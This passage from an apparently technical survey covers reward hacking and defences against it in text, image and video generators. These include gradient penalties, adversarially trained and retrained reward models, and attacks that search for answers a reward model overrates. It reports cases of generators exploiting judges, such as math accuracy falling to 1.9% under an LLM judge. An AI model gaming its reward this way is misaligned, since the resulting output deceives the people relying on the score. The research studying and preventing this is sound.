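One backward pass gives this estimate for every possible single-token replacement. The method then computes exact scores for the most promising replacements, keeps one only if it scores higher, and makes an ordinary policy-gradient update. It considers only tokens that the generator gives a probability above 1 in 10,000.

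The task was to fill an eight-token gap in a story so that the whole passage was as probable as possible according to a second language model. Over five runs, the best of eight answers consistently scored higher than with ordinary policy-gradient training. The answers also stayed more varied, although the average score was about the same. Random replacements brought no gain, so the gradient carries useful information about whole-word changes. The experiment provides little evidence about overoptimization, because the score defined the task and there was no separate preference for it to misrepresent.

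Other methods use the gradient only during generation. For example, *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) uses it to choose words to insert where the model is uncertain, without changing the model's weights. None of these studies compared an ordinary reward model with an adversarially trained one. That comparison would be especially interesting with soft embeddings, because the generator could exploit mixtures of words that no reward model has learned to score.

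### Penalizing steepness in the generator's weights

Researchers who use policy gradients can still penalize steepness without changing the reward model. The gradient penalty of Ackermann and colleagues leads to this objective, where $J$ is the average reward:

$$\max_\theta\; J(\theta) - \gamma\,\|\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\|^2$$

Differentiating the penalty exactly would require second derivatives. They avoid this by computing the gradient twice, the second time after a small step of size $\varepsilon$ along the first gradient:

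$$\tfrac12\nabla_\theta\|\nabla_\theta J\|^2 \approx \frac{\nabla_\theta J(\theta+\varepsilon\nabla_\theta J) - \nabla_\theta J(\theta)}{\varepsilon}$$

Both calculations use the same sampled answers. In one set of experiments, this lengthened each weight update from 60 to 150 milliseconds, but generating the answers took 7.4 seconds, so the total time rose by only about 1%. By contrast, Kim and Sim's method roughly doubles the computation.

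The main test with a learned reward model used AlpacaFarm, a collection of instructions. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small commercial language model, chose between pairs of answers to provide the reward model's training data. It also judged the finished generators by comparing their answers with reference answers. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each generator won:

| Training | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
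|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 12.8 | 20.6 | 26.3 |
| No restraint | 12.8 | 21.7 | 44.2 |
| Kullback–Leibler penalty | 16.9 | 27.6 | 52.8 |
| Kullback–Leibler penalty with resets | 17.4 | 27.1 | 49.2 |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5 | 29.2 | 59.2 |

The resets periodically replace the penalty's reference model with the current generator. The gradient penalty did best at every size, and its lead was largest for the largest model. These results use early stopping, so they compare the generators near their best and don't show how quickly each would have declined with more training.

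Ackermann and colleagues repeated the whole process for the middle size with two more reward models. The gradient penalty's advantage was clearest when the reward model was less accurate, while resets did slightly better with the most accurate one. Three reward models are too few to establish a trend, but one would expect this pattern if the penalty kept the generator away from the reward model's errors.

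The school mathematics problems give a clearer picture because a program can check the answers. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, larger than the one described earlier, initially answered 37.5% of them correctly. When another language model judged the answers during training, accuracy fell to 1.9% without a penalty, but rose to 55.5% with a Kullback–Leibler penalty and 67.8% with the gradient penalty. When a program checked the answers instead, accuracy reached 72.9% without a penalty and 75.7% with the gradient penalty. The gradient penalty therefore helps far more when the generator can fool the judge, though it still helps a little when the generator can't fool the correctness check.

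Some of that smaller gain may come from steadier training. On harder mathematics problems, also checked by a program, unrestrained training raised accuracy on the most difficult group from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 updates, but accuracy then fell to 14.3%. With the gradient penalty, it reached 16.2%. Ackermann and colleagues call the unrestrained model's focus on easier questions a form of reward hacking, but a more robust reward model couldn't correct it because it doesn't come from a mistake in the reward.

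### Reward models trained on altered answers

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, changed the reward model itself. They trained reward models with 3 billion parameters on human and other preference data, and added one of several kinds of altered text:

- typing errors, such as missing letters and repeated words
- token swaps chosen with the reward model's gradient, using the same kind of estimate as Renard and colleagues
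- unrelated sentences inserted into an answer
- paraphrases, which should score the same as the original
- small changes to the token embeddings, found with a single step of PGD

For the first three, the training loss included a penalty whenever the altered answer $y'$ scored higher than the original $y$:

$$\mathcal L = \mathcal L_{\text{pair}} + w\,\max\big(0,\; r(y')-r(y)\big)^2$$

There is no penalty for scoring a damaged answer lower than the original, which makes sense because errors and irrelevant sentences usually make an answer worse. A combined method used every kind of alteration except paraphrases, which had added little robustness.

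They then attacked the reward models on 100 prompts, each with one preferred and three rejected answers. They had selected only prompts for which every model gave the preferred answer the highest score. An automatic search edited each rejected answer for up to 512 rounds, and succeeded if the edited answer overtook the preferred one. For inserted sentences, the attack succeeded if the insertion raised the preferred answer's score at all. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded:

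| Training | Typing errors | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model | Inserted sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.3 | 95.3 | 99.3 | 2.33 |
| Typing errors | 67.0 | 88.0 | 96.0 | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 73.7 | 68.3 | 97.0 | 2.04 |
| Embedding changes (PGD) | 89.0 | 92.7 | 98.0 | 1.99 |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0 | 92.0 | 97.7 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrases | 92.7 | 94.0 | 98.7 | 2.23 |
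| Combined | 62.7 | 64.7 | 97.0 | 0.03 |

The combined method cut the success rate of gradient-guided word swaps from 95.3% to 64.7%, but it hardly affected swaps proposed by a language model, which still succeeded 97.0% of the time. The second attack matters more for policy-gradient training because it works much like a generator that writes plausible text and learns which versions score well. It substitutes words that fit the context and needs only the reward model's scores.

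The success rates exaggerate the weakness. The search could make hundreds of edits, and the combined method made language-model swaps take more rounds, 83 on average instead of 49. Some of the heavily edited answers may have become better than the originals, in which case a higher score would be correct. The results still show that robustness against one kind of change can carry over poorly to another.

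PGD on the embeddings, the closest equivalent of adversarial training for images, was one of the weaker methods. The researchers trained reward models with each method at several strengths, then calculated the rank correlation between training strength and the number of edits an attack needed, where 1 is a perfect match. For PGD, the correlation was 0.35 against gradient-guided swaps and 0.17 against language-model swaps. For training on gradient-guided swaps, it was 0.87 and 0.72 against the same two attacks.

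PGD may have done poorly for at least two reasons. The first is that the search took only one step, and a one-step search had also failed to protect Mądry and colleagues' image classifiers. The second is that a small region around a token's embedding may contain no other token, so the training covers inputs that never occur in text. This second reason wouldn't apply to images, because a small region around a picture is full of other possible pictures. PGD's weakness in text is therefore not a strong reason to expect it to fail for image reward models.

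### Tuning language models on the robust reward models

Resistance to attacks is useful only if it leads to better generators. Tamber and colleagues trained reward models with 8 billion parameters, with and without the combined method, and used each to tune a language model of the same size. The policy-gradient method compared four answers to each prompt, and a Kullback–Leibler penalty of two different strengths restrained the generator. Another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the tuned models' answers to 1,774 prompts and saw each pair in both orders:

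| Adversarial training | Kullback–Leibler penalty | Robust reward model's generator won | Tied | Ordinary reward model's generator won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 11.1% | 42.6% |
| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 11.0% | 42.5% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 14.0% | 39.9% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 15.3% | 38.9% |

All four differences were statistically significant but small. Excluding ties, the generators tuned on robust reward models won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. They also tended to drift less from the original model, and those tuned on the most strongly trained reward models drifted least. It is unlikely that they drifted less simply because they had learned less, since the judge preferred them.

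At the high setting, adversarial training made the reward model slightly worse at predicting preferences on held-out comparisons, but generators tuned on it still beat those tuned on the ordinary reward model. This suggests that robustness itself helped, not just better scoring of ordinary answers. Choosing between the reward models by accuracy alone would have led to the worse generator.

It is less clear that the robust reward models prevented overoptimization. Tuning on the ordinary reward model still improved the generator overall, since it beat the untuned model by 55.5% to 39.2% under the weaker penalty. If robustness mainly blocked exploits, its advantage should also have been larger under the weaker penalty, which gives the generator more freedom to find them. But the lead at the high setting was 4.0 percentage points under the weaker penalty and 6.9 under the stronger one, though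 that difference may be due to chance. As with Kim and Sim's experiments, longer runs would be a better test.

### Searching for answers that fool the reward model

Bukharin and colleagues did run training long enough for the ordinary generator to decline. Their method in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, called Adv-RM, doesn't start from an existing answer and alter it. It trains a separate language model to write answers that one reward model likes and another dislikes. If $r_1$ is the reward model under attack and $r_2$ is the other one, the attacking model receives the reward

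$$r_{\text{attack}}(y) = \begin{cases} r_1(y) - \lambda\, r_2(y) & \text{if } r_1(y) > T \\ r_1(y) - C & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The threshold $T$ is the average score that $r_1$ gives to ordinary answers to the same prompt, and the constant $C$ makes the second case always worse than the first. The attacking model must therefore meet the threshold on $r_1$ before it can gain from a low score on $r_2$. The weight $\lambda$ was around 10, because with equal weights the search often found answers that scored well on both reward models, only to different degrees.

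The method treats disagreement as a sign of poor quality, which works only when the disagreement is large. In a test with a gold reward model, the correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 for ordinary answers and −0.70 for the attacking model's answers. Penalizing disagreement throughout training would therefore mostly add noise. This fits GARDO's design, which penalizes only the most uncertain images.

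The search also worked against large, widely used reward models. In the sampled cases, people agreed that the model had preferred the worse answer 100% of the time for a 27-billion-parameter model, 83% for a 70-billion-parameter model and 79% for a 340-billion-parameter model. The overrated answers had obvious faults, such as nonsense in the middle or missing punctuation. These faults differed between models, and other models usually didn't overrate the same answers.

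To repair a reward model, Bukharin and colleagues paired each overrated answer with an ordinary answer of above-average score and recorded the ordinary one as preferred, which required no human labeling. They added about 1,000 of these pairs to the original comparisons, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the search for overrated answers. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded. Adding more than about 1,000 examples made the tuned generators worse, possibly because the examples were too similar.

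They then used the repaired 8-billion-parameter reward models to tune language models by policy-gradient training. Generators kept improving on the original model for two to three times as many updates as with an ordinary reward model. In the experiment with a gold reward model, ordinary training reached its best score after about 50 updates and then declined, while training on the repaired reward model declined very little. However, the peak gold score rose only slightly.

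The benefit is therefore mainly a wider margin for error. Someone who could measure true preference throughout training could stop an ordinary run at its peak and get a generator almost as good. But such measurements are expensive and the peak is easy to miss, so a reward model that stays reliable for longer is still valuable. A simpler method, which adds answers from other prompts to the comparison data, was also highly competitive, though training with it was less stable.

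Achieving the wider margin took three times as much computing time. Training an ordinary reward model took 32 GPU-hours on A100 processors and tuning a generator took 192, for a total of 224. Each round of Adv-RM trains an attacking model, which takes as long as tuning a generator, and then a new reward model. Two rounds therefore add 448 GPU-hours and bring the total to 672. Developers who tune many generators on the same reward model would need the extra GPU-hours only once.

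Adv-RM can't find answers that both reward models overrate. In the gold-model experiment, the two models learned from the same comparisons and differed only in the random order of the data, so they probably shared any misleading patterns in those comparisons. Attacks on the large reward models rarely carried over to other models, which suggests that the search mostly found quirks of single models. A generator could still exploit the mistakes that the models share.

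## Exploits that involve large changes, and rewards retrained on them

The main objection to robust reward models starts from the mismatch between the small changes that adversarial training covers and the large ones that a generator can make:

1. Adversarial training lowers the loss only on pictures within a small radius of the comparison data.
2. Reward-gradient fine-tuning does not keep the generator's pictures within that radius.
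3. Reward models overvalue some features that people can plainly see, because those features went along with people's choices in the data.
4. A generator can therefore raise a robust reward model's score by exaggerating those features until the picture gets worse.

The first two premises are hard to dispute, but it is less clear how much of the damage comes from visible features and how much a generator's outputs change.

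### Saturation in a linear reward model

Suppose the linear reward model from the worked example gives colour saturation a weight of 0.4, in addition to the weight of 0.5 it gives quality. Raters mildly preferred vivid pictures, so the preferred pictures in the data are on average 0.3 units more saturated than the rejected ones. Saturation then adds 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 to the average margin. Adversarial training at a radius of 0.01 reduces this only to 0.4 × (0.3 − 0.02) = 0.112, so the robust model keeps the weight. A generator that raises saturation by 5 units gains 2.0 points, the same as if it had raised quality by 4 units.

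People's liking for saturation has a limit, however. If a shift of $s$ units is really worth $0.4s - 0.2s^2$, the reward and the true value come apart like this:

| Shift in saturation | Change in reward | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 5 | 2.0 | −3.0 |

The true value follows the same kind of curve that Gao and colleagues found for best-of-$n$ sampling. The two columns almost agree near the data. For two pictures that differ by 0.3, the reward model predicts that 53.0% of people will choose the more vivid one, and the true figure is 52.5%. Detecting this difference would take about 50,000 such comparisons, and even then a linear model couldn't represent the curve's bend.

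A larger radius is a poor remedy, because removing saturation requires a radius above 0.15, which would also remove every other feature with an average difference below 0.3.

### Which failures are small-scale

The documented failures of image generators include both faint patterns and large visible changes:

| Failure | Could a robust reward model stop it? |
|---|---|
| Fine noise over the whole picture | Plausibly |
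| Grids and other repeated patterns | Plausibly, while they are faint |
| Animal textures on the wrong animal | Partly |
| Strong colours and unrequested styles | No |
| Distorted objects and extra limbs | No |
| Nearly the same picture every time | No |

Even noise is not always an exploit of the reward model. He et al. rewarded a generator for rendering text accurately in its images, and the images became noisy, with blurry backgrounds. That reward ignores everything except the text, so making it robust would not restore the backgrounds. In other cases the noise comes from the sampler. Liu et al. describe a method called CPS, whose developers found that the random noise added during policy-gradient training leaves traces that a reward model may score as fine texture. The developers changed the sampler rather than the reward model.

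Liu and colleagues also link over-stylized pictures to rewards for aesthetics, and deformed objects to rewards for matching the prompt. This division is too neat, because *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* found deformed objects with both kinds of reward. It also found that the rewards for matching the prompt led to plainer scenes built around one object. Such scenes are easier for an object detector, and robustness within a small radius would not change that.

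### Removing the faint patterns

Defenders of robust reward models can reply that faint patterns are the cheapest way to raise the score, so removing them should push the generator towards real quality. The linear example supports this up to a point. Suppose the ordinary model also has the 10,000 faint patterns from before, with a weight of 0.01 each, and that they neither improve nor spoil the picture. The generator follows the raw gradient until its score has risen by 2 points:

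| Reward model | Rise in quality | Rise in saturation | Change in true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.52 |
| Robust | 2.4 | 2.0 | 1.24 |

At the same score, the robust model gives more than twice the true gain, but it also produces much more saturation. With further training, the saturation cancels out the true gain, which peaks at 1.31 when the robust score has risen by 2.6 points and is gone by the time it has risen by 5.3.

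The ordinary model leads to the same peak, but by then its score has risen by 9 points, mostly because of the patterns. A robust reward model would therefore raise the peak only if the patterns visibly damage the picture, as the fine noise from ImageReward does. An illustration by Kim and Sim fits the reply. DRaFT-LV raised the HPSv2.1 score while other measures and the pictures got worse, but with a flattened reward all the measures rose.

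The original generator also limits how far tuning can shift the pictures, at least when a Kullback–Leibler penalty ties the tuned generator to it. Suppose saturation in the original pictures is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Tuning under a penalty of strength $\beta$ then shifts the average saturation by $0.4/\beta$. The shift is 1 unit when $\beta = 0.4$, which gives the saturation people like best, and 5 units when $\beta = 0.08$.

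But this restraint, like a robust reward model, is strong against faint patterns and weak against saturation. If each faint pattern varies with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the original generator's pictures, all 10,000 together add only $0.01/\beta$ to the score, while saturation alone adds $0.16/\beta$. Stopping the saturation exploit requires new information about how people judge very saturated pictures.

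### Critics that keep learning

In a GAN, the critic, also called the discriminator, keeps providing new information because it trains alongside the generator. It learns to score real pictures high and generated ones low, and the generator trains on the gradient of that score with respect to the picture. If the generator finds a pattern that the critic overrates, the critic's next updates use pictures with that pattern and lower their scores. Distance from the original data matters less because the critic also trains on the generator's latest pictures.

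Retraining alone can go round in circles. In the simplest example, all the real data sits at the point 0, the generator produces a single point $\theta$, and the critic's score is $D(x)=\psi x$. Near the solution, and up to a constant, they change as follows:

$$\frac{d\theta}{dt}=\psi,\qquad \frac{d\psi}{dt}=-\theta-\gamma\psi$$

The generator moves in the direction of the critic's slope $\psi$, and the critic lowers the score at the generator's current point. If $\gamma$ is zero, the generator reaches 0 while the slope is still steep, overshoots, and circles the solution forever. *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) gives the intuition that once generated and real data match, the critic's gradient should be zero, or the generator will move away again.

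The term with $\gamma$ provides this. It comes from a penalty on the critic's input gradient at real pictures, known as $R_1$:

$$R_1=\frac{\gamma}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{real}}\big[\|\nabla_x D(x)\|^2\big]$$

The matching penalty on generated images is called $R_2$. When $\gamma$ is above zero, the slope shrinks and the circle becomes a spiral that ends at the solution.

*Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?* (2018) proves, under certain assumptions, that such penalties make training converge when it starts close enough to the solution. Adding noise to the pictures also works in its simple example. Training does not always converge without either method, or with a popular penalty that pulls the gradient's length towards 1. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern GAN Baseline* (2025) finds that a penalty is also needed when the critic learns from pairs of one real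 and one generated picture, much as a reward model learns from comparisons. It also cites a result that, in a classic GAN, $R_1$ acts roughly like blurring the real data with Gaussian noise.

Retraining corrects large errors on whatever pictures the generator produces, and smoothing keeps those corrections from causing new swings. This is a reason to combine a robust reward model with retraining. The comparison is limited, though, because a discriminator measures realism. Its gradient should vanish once the generated pictures look real, whereas a reward model's gradient should still point towards pictures that people would like better. A strong gradient penalty at the best pictures in the data would remove the training signal for improving on them.

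*FAIL* (2026) applies retrained discriminators to current image generators in two versions. One follows the discriminator's gradient directly. The other uses policy gradients and a Kullback–Leibler penalty, for cases where the discriminator's gradient would require too much computation.

### Retraining an image reward model

*The Image as Its Own Reward* applies the idea to PickScore. It trains the generator, Stable Diffusion 3, with GRPO and compares the average score of the generated pictures with that of a set of reference pictures. If the generated pictures score higher, the method treats this as a sign of reward hacking and adjusts the last two layers of PickScore's image network to score the references higher and the generated pictures lower.

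The generator trained with the retrained reward reached a PickScore of 22.78, up from 21.70 before tuning and close to the 22.82 reached with ordinary GRPO. Yet evaluators preferred its image quality to that of the ordinary GRPO generator in 70.0% of comparisons, so two generators with nearly the same score can differ a great deal in quality.

The generator tuned with the retrained PickScore won 72.6% of comparisons with the untuned generator on aesthetics but still lost on image quality. Retraining had reduced PickScore's bias without removing it. Evaluators preferred the generator tuned with a second critic, built on the general vision network DINO, to the untuned one on aesthetics, quality and fit to the prompt.

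This was policy-gradient training without worst-case perturbations, so it provides little evidence about adversarial robustness. Some of the improvement may also be imitation of Qwen-Image, the newer generator that produced the reference pictures. But imitation can't explain all of it, because people preferred the DINO version to a generator fine-tuned directly on reference pictures in over 70% of comparisons on both aesthetics and quality.

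### Retraining along the reward's gradient

In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) followed the reward model's gradient in a video generator with 1.3 billion parameters. Their reward model scores partly denoised videos in compressed form. The gradient passes through only one denoising step and no decoder, so little along the way can filter out misleading patterns.

With a fixed reward model and no other restraint, the score came close to its maximum within about 20 updates. The videos blurred by update 15, showed grid-like patterns by update 24 and had collapsed by update 100. Su and colleagues then mixed in ordinary training on real videos, which slowed the decline but didn't stop it. After 1,000 updates, the score had risen from 0.636 to 0.742, while the share of videos with clear motion had fallen from 68% to 28%. Generated and real videos had separated almost completely in the reward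 model's internal features. Within a few hundred updates, the generator was producing videos unlike the reward model's training data, which is consistent with the second premise of the objection.

Their remedy updates the reward model about ten times for every generator update. Each update uses a generated video $x_g$, a good real video $x^+$ and a poor real video $x^-$:

$$\mathcal L=-\log\sigma\big(r(x^+)-r(x_g)\big)-\tfrac12\log\sigma\big(r(x^+)-r(x^-)\big)$$

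The first term lowers the score of whatever the generator currently produces. The second uses two real videos, which keeps the score a measure of quality. Two other measures keep the generator close to real videos. The generator gets no extra reward for scoring higher than a real video for the same prompt, and a separate term makes its internal features more like those of that video.

The table shows three of the measures from VBench, an automatic benchmark for video, and the average of all six:

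| Reward model | Updates | Motion | Image quality | Aesthetics | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untuned generator) | 0 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 60.34 | 81.38 |
| Fixed | 500 | 67.06 | 60.01 | 64.17 | 80.60 |
| Retrained, without the two anchors | 300 | 89.67 | 63.75 | 59.56 | 83.60 |
| The same run, later | 750 | 19.44 | 62.10 | 64.03 | 73.42 |
| Retrained, with the two anchors | 600 | 86.72 | 64.40 | 64.47 | 84.05 |

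Retraining without the anchors worked at first and then produced nearly static videos. These score well on frame-to-frame consistency, so the average score understates the damage. The best result with anchors is only slightly higher than the best without them, so the anchors seem mainly to prevent the later decline.

Even that result is uncertain. The appendix lists two anchored runs of 600 updates, which average about 81.0 and 81.4, no better than the untuned generator. Image quality also fell in every tuned version, and no human raters judged the videos. The collapse under a fixed reward is much better supported than the improvement under a retrained one. Su and colleagues did not test an adversarially trained reward model, which might have delayed the early grid patterns.

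A much larger experiment supports anchoring to real data. Liu and colleagues describe DDRL, which penalizes a generator for giving real data a low probability. Its developers tested it with more than a million GPU-hours of training and 10,000 human evaluations, and concluded that this anchor is critical to preventing reward hacking at scale.

### Pessimistic reward models for text

Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, retrained a text reward model before tuning the generator. At each step, the current reward model picks the best of 64 answers from a base generator. Training then lowers the scores of those picks relative to reference answers, and keeps the loss $\mathcal L$ on the human comparisons low:

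$$\min_r\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(y_{\text{best of 64}})-r(y_{\text{reference}})\big]+\beta\,\mathcal L(r)$$

This could reduce the weight on saturation, which a small radius cannot do. If a linear model's scores follow a bell curve, the best of 64 lies about 2.3 standard deviations above the average, so the first term penalizes the spread of the scores over the generator's own outputs. A feature that varies a lot in those outputs but predicts few choices then adds more to the penalty than it gains by predicting choices. Saturation, with an average difference of 0.3, would lose weight sooner than quality, with a difference of 1.

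Xu and colleagues tested the method on summaries of online posts, using models with 1 billion parameters. A larger language model compared each summary with a human-written one. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that the generator won, with its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference generator in brackets:

| Reward model | With a Kullback–Leibler penalty | Without a penalty |
|---|---|---|
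| Ordinary | 40.2 (9.2) | 7.2 (192.6) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0 (11.6) | 40.8 (114.0) |

Without a penalty, training against the ordinary reward model ruined the generator. Training against the pessimistic one did not, even though that generator also moved very far from the original. Moving far is therefore not harmful in itself, which weakens the step from the second premise to the conclusion. But the ordinary reward model with a penalty did almost as well as the best pessimistic result, so the benefit, as with Adv-RM, is mostly a wider margin for error. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and the ordinary one with a penalty scored 91.8. All the generators were small and trained with policy gradients.

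### A reward for known defects

Another way to add information about large failures is to label them. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* does this with ArtifactReward, which asks a vision-language model whether a picture contains unrealistic artifacts and uses the probability of "no" as the reward. An automatic search reworded the question to make the answers match the labels as closely as possible. This required only about 200 labelled pictures and no change to any network's weights.

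ArtifactReward scored the clean picture higher in 161 of the 202 pairs of pictures described earlier and tied in two, an accuracy of 80%, compared with 68% for ImageReward. Grounding DINO gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs, so it usually did not reward the generator for avoiding a defect. The 80% may be somewhat too high if the pairs overlap with the pictures used to tune the question.

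The researchers then added ArtifactReward to the training of Janus-Pro, an image generator with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4o rated the results from 0 to 1:

| Training reward | Realism | Aesthetics | Fit to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.547 | 0.553 | 0.434 |
| HPS | 0.475 | 0.653 | 0.416 |
| HPS and ArtifactReward | 0.661 | 0.582 | 0.426 |

HPS alone made the pictures more attractive but less realistic. The added reward reversed the loss of realism but removed most of the aesthetic gain, partly because the colours became less saturated. Whether losing that gain is a drawback depends on how much of it people would have endorsed.

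This is direct evidence that labels can reduce visible defects that existing reward models miss. But ArtifactReward stays fixed during training, so a generator could eventually find defects that it misses too. The experiment was also a mild test because it used policy gradients. A generator that follows the gradient of a vision-language model's answer to a single question could find that answer easy to exploit.

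### A frozen critic with many questions

*Diffusion-DRF* (2026) follows the gradient of a vision-language model that it never retrains. To guard against exploitation, it uses several questions for each prompt instead of a single score. The questions cover whether the video fits the prompt, obeys physics and looks good, and each has a prepared yes-or-no answer and a short explanation. The frozen critic, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters, receives the generated video and the question, and the loss is higher when the critic assigns a lower probability to the prepared answer, token by token. For physics and visual quality, the critic also receives a real video with the same caption. The gradient passes back through the critic, the decoder and the last four denoising steps.

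The researchers tuned the same base generator as Su and colleagues with several rewards, and report each at its best checkpoint on VBench-2.0, a newer version of the benchmark:

| Reward | Overall score |
|---|---|
| None | 52.99 |
| PickScore | 49.62 |
| VideoAlign, a reward model for video | 53.55 |
| Frozen critic, one yes-or-no question | 53.70 |
| Frozen critic, all questions and explanations | 55.38 |
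| The same, without the real videos | 53.15 |

Three runs of the full method scored between 55.22 and 55.72, so chance does not explain its lead. Sixteen annotators also compared how well the videos matched their prompts. They preferred the tuned generator in 29% of comparisons and the untuned one in 17%, and saw no difference in the rest.

The critic's gradient was informative even without adversarial training. The researchers damaged parts of real videos with blur, noise or frozen frames. These parts made up about 10% of each video but received 25% of the gradient, compared with 13% when the critic gave only yes-or-no answers. A robust critic might do better still, but the result shows that asking a critic a more detailed question can also improve its input gradient. The test measured only where the gradient was large, and a gradient can be large in the right place but still point towards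 a bad repair.

Much of the gain depends on the real videos. Without them, or with real videos from other captions, the score did not differ from the untuned generator's by more than chance. Tuning with questions about only one of the three topics made the generator worse, which suggests that it exploited those questions. More detailed questions delayed exploitation of a fixed critic but did not prevent it, since the full method still collapsed after about 3,000 updates. Its best checkpoint also took roughly three times as many GPU-hours as VideoAlign's.

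## What adversarial training costs in accuracy, data and compute

Kim and Sim considered a robust reward model impractical because it would need "an extensive expressive model and labeled data", but they did not test this. The three theoretical papers they cite are about how large or complex a robust network must be, not how many labels it needs. Results from image classifiers suggest that compute and labels are manageable and lost accuracy is the more serious worry.

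### Why robustness can lower accuracy

Faint features often carry real information, as in Tsipras and colleagues' artificial data, so a network that gives them up loses accuracy. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, describe the conflict by splitting a classifier's error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{error under attack} = \text{ordinary error} + \Pr\big[\text{right on } x \text{ but wrong on some } x+\delta\big]$$

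Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each part:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}\Big[L\big(f(x),y\big)+\beta\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The first term rewards correct answers. The second, weighted by $\beta$, penalizes any change in the network's answer, whether or not the answer was correct. The second term is zero for a network that gives every picture the same answer, so a large $\beta$ pushes the network towards ignoring differences between pictures.

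For a reward model, the second part of the error is the pairs it ranks correctly but by too small a lead to withstand an attack. Many preferences are close. If 60% of people choose one picture over another, the true lead under the Bradley–Terry model is only 0.41 points, and an attack that cuts the lead by more than that reverses the order. Errors on such pairs matter less than errors on clear ones, so accuracy under attack would probably make a reward model look worse than it is.

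### How accurate robust classifiers are now

RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, tests its entries with AutoAttack. Its best reliable result on CIFAR-10 comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. On ImageNet, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, went well beyond earlier results with a method called AdvXL. The table gives the percentage of pictures classified correctly:

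| Data and $L_\infty$ radius | Network | No attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary | 94.8 | 0.0 |
| | Mądry and colleagues | 87.1 | 44.0 |
| | Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.7 | 73.7 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Best before AdvXL | 78.9 | 59.6 |
| | AdvXL | 83.9 | 71.0 |

Another CIFAR-10 entry, MeanSparse, scored 75.3% on AutoAttack, but a different attack reduced this to 73.1%.

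*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 robust classifiers with ordinary ones. Among those with an ordinary counterpart of the same design, the robust networks were less accurate on unattacked images by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The gap was 4.0 points for CIFAR-10 networks trained with an $L_2$ radius of 0.5. These averages include many old networks. On ImageNet, the average accuracy of robust networks on unattacked images rose from 62.6% for those published in 2019 to 77.4% for those from 2024. AdvXL, which is not in the comparison, is more accurate than any robust ImageNet network that was included, but less accurate than the best ordinary network, which reaches 91.0%.

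The larger loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 could be a bad sign for reward models. The image size and perturbation radius are the same as for CIFAR-10, but the network has to distinguish 100 classes instead of ten. CIFAR-100 also has only a tenth as many training images per class, which may explain part of the loss.

Losing eight percentage points of accuracy would hurt a reward model more than a classifier. PickScore predicts about 70% of people's choices on its test data, and guessing would get 50%, so the loss would remove about two-fifths of its advantage over guessing.

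### Labels and other data

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues prove in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) that robustness can require far more training examples than ordinary accuracy. In their simplest case, two classes differ slightly in each of $d$ features, and random noise obscures the differences. A single labelled example can be enough to classify new ones accurately, but the number needed to resist an $L_\infty$ attack grows roughly as $\sqrt d$, whatever the learning method.

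Suppose a learner has to tell two classes apart using 10,000 features. Each feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with noise of standard deviation 5, and the learner has to discover which class has which sign. If it uses a single example as its weights, it will classify more than 99.9% of new examples correctly, because the errors in the weights mostly cancel out. But an attacker who moves every feature by 0.5 can exploit all those errors at once, which reduces accuracy almost to zero. Averaging ten examples shrinks the errors enough to raise accuracy under the same attack to about 99%.

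The best robust classifiers were trained on far more data than preference datasets contain. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best network on 300 million synthetic pictures, 6,000 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set, and AdvXL used more than a billion pictures from the web. In comparison, Pick-a-Pic, the source of PickScore's training data, contains over 500,000 comparisons, and HPDv2, the dataset behind HPSv2, contains about 800,000 choices. Even the 27-billion-parameter reward model used only 5 million pairs of votes.

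Most of the classifiers' extra data did not need human labels. When a generator is used to make a picture of a horse, the label is already known, and AdvXL used the captions that came with its web pictures. A generator can make a pair of pictures, but it can't supply people's real choice between them. However, the second term of the TRADES loss doesn't use labels, since it only penalizes the network for giving a different answer after the input is perturbed. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) prove in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that unlabelled examples can make up for the missing labelled ones in Schmidt and colleagues' model.

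A reward model could learn in a similar way, from two kinds of data:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal L_{\text{pair}}+\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x,c}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\big(r(x+\delta,c)-r(x,c)\big)^2\Big]$$

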